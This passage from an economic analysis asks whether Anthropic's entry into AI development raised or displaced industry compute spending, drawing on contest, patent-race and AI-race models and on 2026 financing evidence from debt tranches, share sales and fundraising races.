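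*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) attributes the fall to weaker rivalry. When one bidder values the prize much more than the others, the others have little reason to try, and removing that bidder makes them compete harder. The paper also shows that the case for exclusion depends critically on the rule that the highest bidder always wins. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that the case for exclusion fails in a Tullock contest between bidders who value the prize differently. This result is consistent with the very efficient entrant that lowered total spending from $267 billion to $192 billion, because Fang's bidders all get the same effort for a dollar, while that entrant gets its compute at a quarter of the leader's price.

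So far the AI market looks more like a Tullock contest than an all-pay auction. OpenAI and Anthropic both have revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year, so the company with the second-largest budget still earns a lot. But companies may be spending in the hope of a bigger prize, such as being the first to build AI that makes every other product obsolete. If they expect the winner to take everything and think the company with the largest budget is nearly sure to win, the all-pay auction becomes more relevant, and a strong entrant is more likely to discourage its rivals from spending.

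### Paying at the start or along the way

Contest models usually treat spending as a single decision. Patent-race models add time, and their results depend on when firms pay.

*Market structure and innovation* (Loury 1979) models a race in which each firm makes one payment at the start, and a larger payment gives it a better chance of success in every later month. The first firm to succeed wins the prize. As the number of rivals grows, each firm invests less, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are working on it. If firms don't discount future income, their expected profits take the same form as in a Tullock contest.

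*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes when firms pay. A firm pays a fixed fee to enter and then running costs until somebody succeeds. With this timing, each firm spends at a higher rate as the number of rivals grows. One reason is that a firm can stop paying once a rival wins, whereas in Loury's race it has already paid the full cost. Another is that a firm with few rivals can save money by working slowly, which gets riskier as more firms join.

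Spending faster doesn't necessarily mean spending more in total. The next table shows a hypothetical Lee and Wilde race for a $600 billion prize. It assumes no entry fee and no discounting, and a firm must quadruple its yearly spending to double its chance of success in a given month. With two firms, the race lasts three years on average.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending per firm ($ billion) | 33 | 48 |
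| Yearly spending, all firms ($ billion) | 67 | 144 |
| Average length of the race (years) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Expected spending per firm over the race ($ billion) | 100 | 80 |
| Expected spending over the race, all firms ($ billion) | 200 | 240 |

The third firm causes strong crowding in when spending is measured per year. The older firms' combined annual spending rises from $67 billion to $96 billion, so r exceeds d by 0.61. Over the whole race, however, they spend $160 billion instead of $200 billion, so d exceeds r by 0.5. A jump in OpenAI's annual compute bill after a move by Anthropic might therefore be money that OpenAI would have spent later anyway.

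Owned data centres fit Loury's assumption fairly well, because Google and Meta pay for most of a data centre before they know how good the resulting models will be. But the owner can use it for something else or rent it out if its own models disappoint, as xAI did with Colossus 1. The owner then loses much less than the full price, so the risk of losing the race should discourage investment less than it does in Loury's model.

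Lee and Wilde's model fits rented compute only if the developer can stop renting. Anthropic could leave its original SpaceX contract at short notice, but its much larger contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Signing such a contract is economically close to building a data centre, even though the payments look like running costs in the accounts. Lee and Wilde's result should therefore apply mainly to the compute spending that Anthropic and OpenAI can cancel.

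Both models also assume that the race ends. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of each other. If a new race starts as soon as the old one finishes, the higher yearly spending in the table continues indefinitely, and crowding in no longer just means spending sooner. But each victory would be worth less, because the winner would lead for 20 months instead of three years. Firms that expected this would spend less than the table suggests.

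An entrant's effect on spending also depends on its starting position. In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* considers races in which experience accumulates, and finds that a follower that can't jump ahead of the leader gives up, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. An entrant that started well behind and had no way to jump ahead would have no reason to spend much, and its rivals would have no reason to react to it. Anthropic was unusually well placed to avoid this problem because some of its first employees had led the work on GPT-3.

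### Profits and customers

Firms' existing profits also affect how much they spend. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey by Gilbert (2006), defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm would earn if it invested in research and what it would earn if it didn't. An entrant can change both amounts.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and could earn $14 billion with a new technology that makes the old one obsolete. It gains only $4 billion by innovating, because the new profits replace the old ones. A firm that currently earns nothing would gain the full $14 billion. But if an entrant will introduce the technology unless the monopolist does, the monopolist would lose the $10 billion anyway, so it too gains $14 billion by innovating first. This is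 a good reason to expect a new competitor to raise spending by companies with a profitable business that AI might replace, such as Google with its search advertising. But if OpenAI already posed that threat to Google, Anthropic added less to it.

Joseph Schumpeter, writing two decades before Arrow, thought that large firms in concentrated markets were often better placed to pay for research. Gilbert's survey finds that much of the disagreement depends on whether an inventor can keep others from using the invention. Arrow assumed a perfect and permanent exclusive right. When rivals can invent the same thing independently, each additional competitor tends to reduce what any one firm can earn from it, which can reduce research. Several companies have built similar language models, so AI developers don't have anything like the exclusive right Arrow assumed. On this point, Schumpeter's argument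 fits them better.

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined the two effects in 2005. They found that as competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, in an inverted U. When firms are level, competition reduces what they earn by staying level, so they gain more by getting ahead. When one firm is well behind, competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less hard. As competition intensifies, industries more often have a clear leader and discouraged followers, and innovation declines. The curve doesn't give a value for d or r, because it relates innovation to profit margins, not spending to the number of firms, but it suggests that an entrant provokes more spending where the leading companies are close together and still have comfortable profits.

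The total also depends on where the entrant's customers come from. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, use "business stealing" to mean that existing firms sell less because a new one has entered. In their main case, markets attract too many firms, because an entrant counts the customers it takes from others as a gain, while society gains little from the switch and bears another set of start-up costs. In their simplest example, seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and thirteen enter when five would be best.

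Their example also gives a rough way to split up d. A third firm in that market takes two-thirds of its sales from the older two and gets the rest from new customers. The computing needed to serve customers should move in about the same proportions. But the third firm pays its own start-up costs in full, and the older firms don't get theirs back. For an AI developer, serving customers means inference, while research and training are closer to a start-up cost. Epoch AI estimated that inference made up about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If two-thirds of that replaced rivals' inference and the rivals left their research budgets alone, d would be only about 0.27.

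The weak point in this calculation is its assumption about research budgets, since developers choose how much to spend and one that loses revenue may have to cut back. The entrant may also bring in more new customers than the example allows. Mankiw and Whinston showed that entry is less likely to be excessive, and can even be insufficient, when firms sell different products and buyers value variety. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) showed that markets always attract too few firms if a newcomer leads the existing ones to produce more. An AI developer that persuaded cautious companies to try AI for the first time might have that effect, since some of those companies would later buy from its rivals.

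### What decides the sign

The size of the prize affects how much everyone spends but not the sign of the net effect. If the prize in a Tullock contest doubles, all spending doubles and d − r stays the same. To change the sign, the entrant has to change the size of the prize. The table shows how large that change would need to be if the firms are equal.

| Firms before entry | Rise in the prize that keeps older firms' spending from falling | Fall in the prize that cancels the whole rise in total spending |
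|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 11% |
| 4 | 17% | 6% |

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about what AI will be worth. If Anthropic was the fifth equal competitor and its success convinced the other four that the market was 20% larger than they had thought, those four would have spent more than if Anthropic had never entered. If Anthropic instead started a price war that cut the industry's expected profits by 10%, its entry would have lowered total spending.

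An entrant can't rely on its own spending to enlarge the prize in this way. Corchón considers a prize that grows as firms spend more, which could describe AI if better models attract more customers. If every dollar spent adds 20 cents to the prize, all the firms spend a quarter more than they would for a fixed prize. But they do so with or without the entrant, and d − r doesn't change. For r to exceed d, the entrant would have to raise rivals' estimate of the market by more than its extra spending would justify, for example by finding a kind of customer that nobody knew would pay.

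The net effect also depends on whether another company would have taken the entrant's place. Each of n equal firms in a Tullock contest expects a profit of V/n², where V is the prize. With a $600 billion prize, that is $67 billion each for three firms and $37.5 billion each for four. If a company could earn $50 billion by putting the same effort into another business, exactly three will enter. If one of the three had never existed, another company would have entered in its place, and total spending would still have been $400 billion. The large effects in the earlier tables therefore require suitable entrants to be scarce, which was also disputed in the debate over Amazon's investment.

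Founders and investors may not calculate so carefully. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines firms that overestimate how much their own effort improves their chances. More overconfidence always attracts more entrants. It also raises each firm's spending when the overconfidence is mild relative to the number of firms, but lowers it when the overconfidence is severe. Overconfident firms can together spend more than the prize is worth, which can't happen in the ordinary version of the contest. Overconfidence would therefore make a replacement for Anthropic more likely, and $600 billion of expected profit would not be a firm ceiling on what developers might spend.

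Several developers already compete, and none holds half of the compute. Under these conditions, theory with a fixed prize suggests that an entrant raises total spending by less than it spends itself, with d larger than r. Evidence that rivals were closely matched, could stop spending if they fell behind, or raised their forecasts of the market because of Anthropic would support a higher r. A price war or a shift to winner-take-all competition would lower the net effect, possibly below zero.

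## What economic models of the AI race predict

In the contest models, firms decide how much money to spend. Economists who study the AI race usually take each developer's resources as given instead, and ask how it divides them between making its AI more capable, which they call speed, and making it safe. Their models are therefore more informative about how soon advanced AI arrives than about how much the industry spends, and an entrant can change one without changing the other.

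*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of the AI race. Several teams try to build AI first, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, so e is how much worse it is to lose a safe race than to win it. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) explains that only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams stop once one succeeds. The overview *AI race* adds that the model would fit any technology that disproportionately rewards the first team to develop it and that teams can develop faster by taking fewer precautions. The payoffs don't include spending on compute, so the model has no bearing on d or r, but it does show how teams could speed up without spending more, by cutting precautions.

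### Splitting a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

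The paper examines two changes that match the two sides of the dispute about Anthropic. The first divides a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms, which is full crowding out (d = 1 and r = 0). The second gives every firm more resources, which raises the total.

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the industry faster. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

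| | Two firms | Three firms, same pool | Three firms, new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources per firm ($ billion) | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Industry total ($ billion) | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Share that goes to speed | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Spending on speed ($ billion) | 30 | 36 | 54 |
| Spending on safety ($ billion) | 30 | 24 | 36 |

In the middle column, the entrant does not change total spending but raises spending on speed by $6 billion. Someone who opposed Anthropic's founding because it would hasten AGI could therefore be right even if every dollar Anthropic spent would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google.

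An entrant that brings new money can be analysed in two steps. First, three firms share the old $60 billion, with $20 billion each. Then each firm's resources rise to $30 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, so the second step adds to the effect of the first. If the firms are alike, an entrant hastens AGI whenever their combined resources stay the same or rise. The two effects conflict only if d − r is above 1, because combined resources then fall.

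In the model, the effect of extra resources on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above that number, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, and extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Firms still race in that case because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

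The size of the pool and each firm's resources are assumptions of the model, so its results don't show whether the actual pool is fixed. No firm in the model can raise another $10 billion. A rival can respond to an entrant only by moving resources it already has, which wouldn't change its total spending on compute.

The size of the shift toward speed also depends on how much compute developers can move from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that safety research takes 5% of a developer's compute. If the other 95% already went to speed, moving all of the safety compute would increase speed by only about 5%. Precautions also include tests and delayed releases, so developers could gain more speed by cutting those too. But the compute that serves customers is a much larger source of compute for research, and Gan includes it.

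### An extra developer with its own compute

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what fraction of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The developer's payoff is

**S × e^(−δT) × (pV + B)**

S is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe. T is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and δ is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. V is a prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. B is the value of the business the developer keeps even if a rival wins the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5.

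A developer that speeds up gets its payoff sooner and has a better chance of the prize, but there is less time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe. The added danger threatens every developer's business, and the one that speeds up considers only its own. In Gan's baseline, each of n developers produces 1/n of the industry's hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by everyone would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

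**nδ + κ(n − 1)V/(V + nB)**

Gan calls this the hurdle, and his Proposition 2 is that it always rises when a developer joins. Research shares then rise too, or stay at their maximum, if a month of delay avoids more hazard when developers use more of their compute for research. The table shows his example, in which the prize is worth three times B.

| Developers | Gain from finishing a month sooner | Part of the industry's hazard each produces | Hurdle per month | Compute used for research | Months to finish |
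|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 1/2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 |
| 4 | 2.66% | 1/4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 |

The hurdle is n times the gain in the second column. A third developer raises that gain because each developer has one more rival to win the prize from. A fourth lowers it slightly because the prize becomes a smaller part of what all the developers together stand to gain. The hurdle still rises from 8.3% to 10.6%, but only because each developer produces a quarter of the hazard instead of a third.

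The direction of these changes is more informative than their size, because Gan chose κ so that three developers would use 50% of their compute for research, and took the 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan's baseline also gives each of the n developers 1/n of the hazard, so the total at any given research share is the same however many developers there are. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but it also means that a newcomer makes every existing developer's research less dangerous, which is hard to defend as realistic. Gan therefore examines a second version in which each developer's hazard stays fixed. His formulas and reported values imply roughly the following results.

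| Developers | Compute used for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 35% | 87% |

A third developer still makes the other two race harder, but their research share rises from 35% instead of from 11%, so most of the increase in the baseline came from the normalisation. As the number of developers grows from three to five, research shares fall, but the total risk still rises because a catastrophe could start in two more places.

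Gan assumes that each developer's compute doubles every six months whatever its rivals do. When a developer joins, the older ones keep all their chips and buy no extra ones in response, so d and r, the terms used for Anthropic, are both zero by assumption. Total spending must then rise by exactly what the entrant spends. Because the model assumes this result, it can't be evidence that Anthropic's spending was additional.

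In the model, total spending can rise even as each developer takes longer to finish. In the second version, going from three developers to five raises total compute by two-thirds, but each developer takes about 20 months instead of 18.

Gan's numbers also allow a rough check on what happens when the pool is fixed. If three developers share the compute that two had before, each has two-thirds as much. In the baseline, its research compute goes from 11% of the old amount to 50% of two-thirds, or 33%, which is three times as much. In the version with fixed hazards it goes from 35% to 33%, so no developer speeds up. (The check keeps Gan's research shares, although developers with less compute might choose different ones.)

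More of the pool goes to research in both versions. Whether AI then arrives sooner depends on whether separate research efforts add up. If several teams are looking for a breakthrough that any of them might find, three modest efforts can find it sooner than two larger ones. But if progress depends on the biggest training run one company can afford, splitting the pool further may delay AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is about the sum of all firms' speeds, so it applies best when separate efforts add up.

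Another weakness of Gan's model is that developers' payoffs don't include revenue from customers. Four developers in the baseline can therefore use 95% of their compute for capability research and 5% for safety, leaving none to serve customers. Anthropic relies on its customers' payments, so it couldn't move much of its inference compute to research for long. A real developer that wants to race harder soon has to rent more chips. If it can raise the money, its response is induced spending, which raises r, rather than the reallocation of existing compute that Gan assumes.

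### Fewer competitors can be more dangerous

Polborn reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but nobody knows how loose they can be before they cause a catastrophe. If the least careful competitor crosses that limit, everyone suffers. Otherwise the competitors enter a Tullock contest, where more powerful technology gives a better chance of winning. Polborn finds that a single developer would be safest, two competitors are the most reckless, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

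The disagreement with Gan is narrower than it looks. If V is the value of winning and B the value of avoiding catastrophe, a competitor's incentive to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

**(n − 1)V/[n(V + nB)]**

This is also the part of the gain in Gan's model that comes from better odds of winning the prize, before multiplying by κ. The expression is largest for two competitors when V is less than B, and for three when V is three times B, as in Gan's example. Gan's hurdle keeps rising as more developers join, because each produces a smaller share of the hazard. That share does not shrink in the same way in Polborn's model, because the least careful competitor determines the risk for everyone. Together, the two models give little reason to expect a fifth developer to make the first four race harder, unless its arrival also makes them feel less responsible for the danger.

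Competitors in Polborn's main model don't decide how much to spend either, since they can tighten or loosen their restrictions at no cost. The model therefore can't show whether the more careful competitors would also have smaller budgets.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares two developers with a monopolist. Each developer advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. It wants to continue as long as another month of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the month's risk of disaster. Suppose this risk rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, reaching 2% in month 20 and 3% in month 30. If a monopolist would gain 2% from further progress in month 20, it stops then. If a developer level with its rival would gain 3% in month 30, the two developers stop between months 20 and 30. Competition therefore takes the technology at least as far as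 a monopolist would, assuming, as the paper does, that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage a developer gains from its own progress.

If each month of development cost the same, the last developer to stop would spend at least as much as the monopolist. But neither pays for development in the model, and a developer that had to pay might stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. They find that both race when the danger is low, but that high danger rules out constant racing. Their model also gives development no direct cost, so it has the same limitation for predicting spending.

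An entrant can also give its rivals a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that being first can be so valuable that firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay entering the market to learn from a rival's experiments. If OpenAI had postponed a data centre to see how one of Anthropic's products fared, the postponed spending would count towards d for that period, even though Anthropic had taken no capital or chips from OpenAI. The model is about when firms deploy AI, so it doesn't show how much spending they would hold back.

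### When developers choose how much compute to buy

A model of AI and renewable energy is more useful for total spending, because in it the developer decides how much compute to buy. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, study a developer that chooses a capability level x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. If all its electricity has the same price, its profit is

**θx^λ − Cx^(1+α)**

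The first term is what customers will pay, which reaches θ for the best possible model. The second is the cost of compute, which reaches C. The exponents determine how quickly each amount grows as the model improves.

Gui and Dai treat the concentrated profits in a market with one developer as a strong incentive to race to the frontier. Competition reduces profit margins, which makes developers more sensitive to the cost of energy. They use this result to explain when competition leads developers to choose cleaner power. The same reasoning suggests that a dominant developer can have more reason to expand its compute than competing developers do.

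The profit formula shows how large the effect on spending could be. Suppose the best possible model costs $40 billion to run and a single developer could sell it for $100 billion. A second developer enters, and competition halves what each can charge for a model of any given quality. The table shows what the developers would spend on compute.

| How customers' payments grow as models improve | One developer ($ billion) | Each of two developers ($ billion) | Total with two ($ billion) |
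|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly than costs (λ = 1, α = 1) | 40 | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| As fast as costs (λ = 2, α = 1) | 40 | 40 | 80 |

In the first row, the last improvements to the model earn less than they cost once prices fall. The older developer cuts its spending by more than the newcomer spends, so d − r is about 1.6 and the total falls. In the second row, the best possible model is still worth building at the lower price, so both developers build it, d − r is zero, and total spending doubles. Gui and Dai similarly find that competition restrains developers when the market's potential is moderate, but that when it is strong enough, both push to the frontier even if they have to use fossil power.

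A monopolist in a Tullock contest spends almost nothing until a rival appears. The first row shows the opposite result, since Gui and Dai's monopolist has to build a better model to earn more. AI developers face both incentives, because customers pay more for better models and also switch to whichever company has the best one. The table's calculation includes lower prices but leaves out switching, so it probably understates r.

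Anthropic's recent accounts look more like the second row, since its compute bill rose steeply in the third quarter of 2026 despite its price cuts. But demand for Anthropic's products was also growing rapidly, and the figures cover only Anthropic, the entrant. Estimating d and r would require data on how OpenAI and Google changed their compute budgets when Anthropic reduced what they could charge.

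## Testing whether capital was scarce

AI developers have to raise their money, though economic models of the AI race usually treat each developer's funds as given. How much Anthropic's fundraising reduced the money its rivals could raise depends on how readily investors supplied more, and economists have a simple rule for estimating this.

### The elasticity rule

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1%. The price of capital is the return investors demand. For a loan, this is the interest rate. For a share sale, it is the fraction of the company investors get for each dollar, so a lower valuation means a higher price.

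When an entrant looks for money, it pushes the price up a little. Other companies then raise less, and investors supply more. Let D be the elasticity of the other companies' demand, ignoring its minus sign, and S the elasticity of supply. For each 1% rise in the price, the other companies raise D% less and investors supply S% more. The entrant's money is the sum of these two amounts, so the fraction that comes from other companies is

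**Displaced fraction = D/(D + S)**

The table applies the rule to an invented market in which companies raise $100 billion a year before an entrant raises $4 billion.

| | Investors respond strongly | Investors respond weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Supply elasticity (S) | 3 | 1/3 |
| Rise in the price of capital | 1% | 3% |
| Extra money from investors | $3 billion | $1 billion |
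| Cut by other companies | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Displaced fraction | 25% | 75% |

The two markets would be hard to tell apart from interest rates alone. A rate that started at 6% would rise to 6.06% in the first and 6.18% in the second, and interest rates often move by more than that in a week for unrelated reasons.

For borrowing, D is probably well below 1, because interest is a fairly small part of what compute costs. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year if its price is spread over five years, and interest at 6% adds about $2.3 billion. Raising the rate to 7%, an increase of a sixth, raises the yearly cost by only 3.5%. A developer that buys 1% less compute for each 1% rise in its cost would then borrow about 3.5% less, which makes D about 0.2. With that value, the displaced fractions in the table fall from 25% to 6% and from 75% to 38%. Because rivals would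 cut their borrowing only slightly when rates rise, most of the money an entrant borrows would not be money that rivals would otherwise have borrowed.

The rule assumes that the increase in demand is small and that anyone can raise money by offering a high enough return, but either assumption can fail. For example, a fund that has already reached its limit of 10% of assets in AI can buy Anthropic's shares only by giving up other AI investments. For that fund, S is zero and the displaced fraction is 100%.

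### Lending to Anthropic

The best evidence that capital was plentiful is the debt financing Anthropic's own data centres and chips. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI found that lenders arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Lenders were therefore willing to commit more than five times Anthropic's annualized revenue, mostly because it had promised to pay rent.

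The $34.5 billion in debt for Google's TPUs is split into three tranches, with different interest rates and different rights for lenders if the borrower defaults.

| Tranche | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Place in the queue for repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Ahead of B | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
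| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders have no such promise and depend on Anthropic's payments and the machines' resale value.

The B lenders get 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. This gap includes the value of Broadcom's guarantee, but it also compensates the B lenders for being repaid last, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth. The gap shows that lenders saw a real risk in Anthropic, and the $4.5 billion shows that some of them accepted that risk at a price. The gap doesn't show how much more they would have wanted for lending twice as much, which is what S measures, because even a lender with unlimited money would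 charge a risky borrower more than a safe one.

The higher rate would not have made the project unaffordable either. At 8.5%, interest on the A2 debt would have been $660 million a year higher, less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

The five data centres have similar financing. A developer borrows to construct each building, the cloud company Fluidstack rents it, and Anthropic leases the capacity from Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, which the developer TeraWulf is building, the $3.2 billion of debt still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's promise. Here too, a high rate can reflect a project's risk even when capital isn't scarce.

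Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. One reason to doubt this is that so much of the debt depends on guarantees. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The first deal covered a little over one gigawatt, so guaranteeing all of it on the same terms could expose Broadcom to several hundred billion dollars. Its exposure to each deal shrinks as the developer pays. If Broadcom can guarantee only a limited amount of debt, guarantees for Anthropic could leave too little for OpenAI. But the first deal also gave lenders a tested contract and a market price, which should make the next one easier to arrange. If OpenAI borrows more cheaply because Anthropic went first, that effect belongs in r.

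### Higher interest rates in October

The terms had worsened by autumn. In *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that Blackstone funds planned to provide $9 billion of debt for about 1.5 more gigawatts of TPUs, at yields above 10%.

Comparing this with the B tranche gives a rough estimate of S. If both are the same kind of debt, the total rose from $4.5 billion to $13.5 billion while the rate rose from 8.5% to about 10%. Relative to the midpoints, the quantity rose by 100% and the rate by 16%, so S is about 6. If D is 1, the displaced fraction is about 14%. If the yield was 12% instead of 10%, S is about 3 and the displaced fraction is about 25%.

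These figures are uncertain. The new debt may have a different repayment priority or different guarantees. Lenders had also become warier of AI, and a large fund of semiconductor shares fell by about 16% between 2 and 20 October. If that caution caused part of the rise, lenders were more responsive to price than the calculation suggests.

The more serious problem is that the 10% rate is only what Anthropic pays. Lenders that already hold a lot of one company's debt want a higher return to take more, and this doesn't raise rates for its rivals. Displacement requires OpenAI, or the cloud companies that build for it, to pay more to borrow because of Anthropic. An analyst with access to the loan documents could check whether rates on loans for OpenAI's data centres rose more than rates for similar borrowers outside AI in the weeks after each large Anthropic deal.

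Some people in the industry say that money is the bottleneck. A sponsored article on The Information's website made that case in its headline, drawing on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies need investors' money, so they have an interest in saying so. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave also told the panel that markets would always finance projects whose customers had good credit. If he is right, the shortage is of creditworthy customers, and Anthropic's borrowing doesn't take those away from anyone.

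### Selling shares

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised very large sums from shareholders in 2026. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round at the end of March, at a valuation of $852 billion (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. In its initial public offering in November, it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

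These sums show that there was enough money for more than one frontier developer. They don't show how responsive the supply was, because even a very large pool of money can be fixed. Without Anthropic, investors might have put $187 billion into OpenAI that spring instead of $122 billion, or they might have stopped at $122 billion and bought something else with the rest.

The secondary market, where employees and early backers of private companies sell their shares to other investors, gives a closer view of investors' preferences. *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026) reported that about half a dozen large investors had tried to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares through one broker, Next Round Capital. The broker couldn't find a buyer among hundreds of institutions. Meanwhile, buyers said they had $2 billion ready for Anthropic. Bids valued OpenAI about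 10% below its latest funding round and Anthropic more than 50% above its own.

None of this money would have gone to OpenAI, although it looks like money moving from one developer to the other, because an early investor who sells old shares receives the payment. OpenAI completed its record round the day before Parmar's article appeared, while its old shares were going unsold. Parmar explains that existing investors often join a new round to stay on good terms with the founders, and then sell some of their holdings. Weak resale demand can still hurt a company later by lowering the price investors will pay in its next round.

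Anthropic's existence alone can't explain the missing buyers either. In August 2025, when Anthropic was already four years old, a group including SoftBank and Thrive Capital planned to buy about $6 billion of shares from OpenAI's current and former staff (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). By the following spring, investors had become less confident in OpenAI. One cited slower growth, executive departures and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, as well as competition from Anthropic (Business Insider, *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*).

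Demand for OpenAI's shares then recovered over the summer, after it released better models. Demand for Anthropic's shares stayed very high, with five buyers for every two who wanted OpenAI's. It should have fallen if buyers had been dividing a fixed sum between the two companies. Some traders bought OpenAI's shares partly to hedge the Anthropic shares they already owned.

In September, one broker estimated that investors wanted to buy three to five times as many Anthropic shares as were for sale (Garfinkle, 2026, *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*). Brokers have a reason to exaggerate demand, and the same buyer may approach several of them. But even a much smaller excess would mean that some investors still had money after Anthropic's owners had sold all they wanted. Lack of capital doesn't seem to have limited Anthropic's own spending in this period. Axios reported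 in the spring that Amodei preferred losing some customers in the short term to buying too much compute.

### OpenAI's race to raise money first

The two companies competed for investors most clearly in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had postponed its own public offering until 2027 at the earliest and was seeking private money instead. In mid-September, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that investors were offering money at a $1.2 trillion valuation, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By the end of the month, OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

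In October OpenAI tried to finish the round before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, a summary of a Reuters report, says the two companies were approaching many of the same investors. Some of those investors thought OpenAI wanted to secure money that would otherwise go into Anthropic's offering.

A rush like this can happen whether or not the total is limited. Suppose a pension fund has at most $2 billion to spend on AI this year. The first company to get there can take all of it. Now suppose the fund would put $2 billion into each company, but would pay less for OpenAI's shares after reading Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI has just as much reason to hurry, even though Anthropic isn't taking any of its money. The Reuters report also contains evidence for this second motive, since one source said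 that OpenAI wanted to avoid a side-by-side comparison. 赵, in *报道：OpenAI 计划在Anthropic上市前加快融资步伐*, adds that OpenAI had large infrastructure bills to pay and wanted reserves in case it had to postpone its public offering again.

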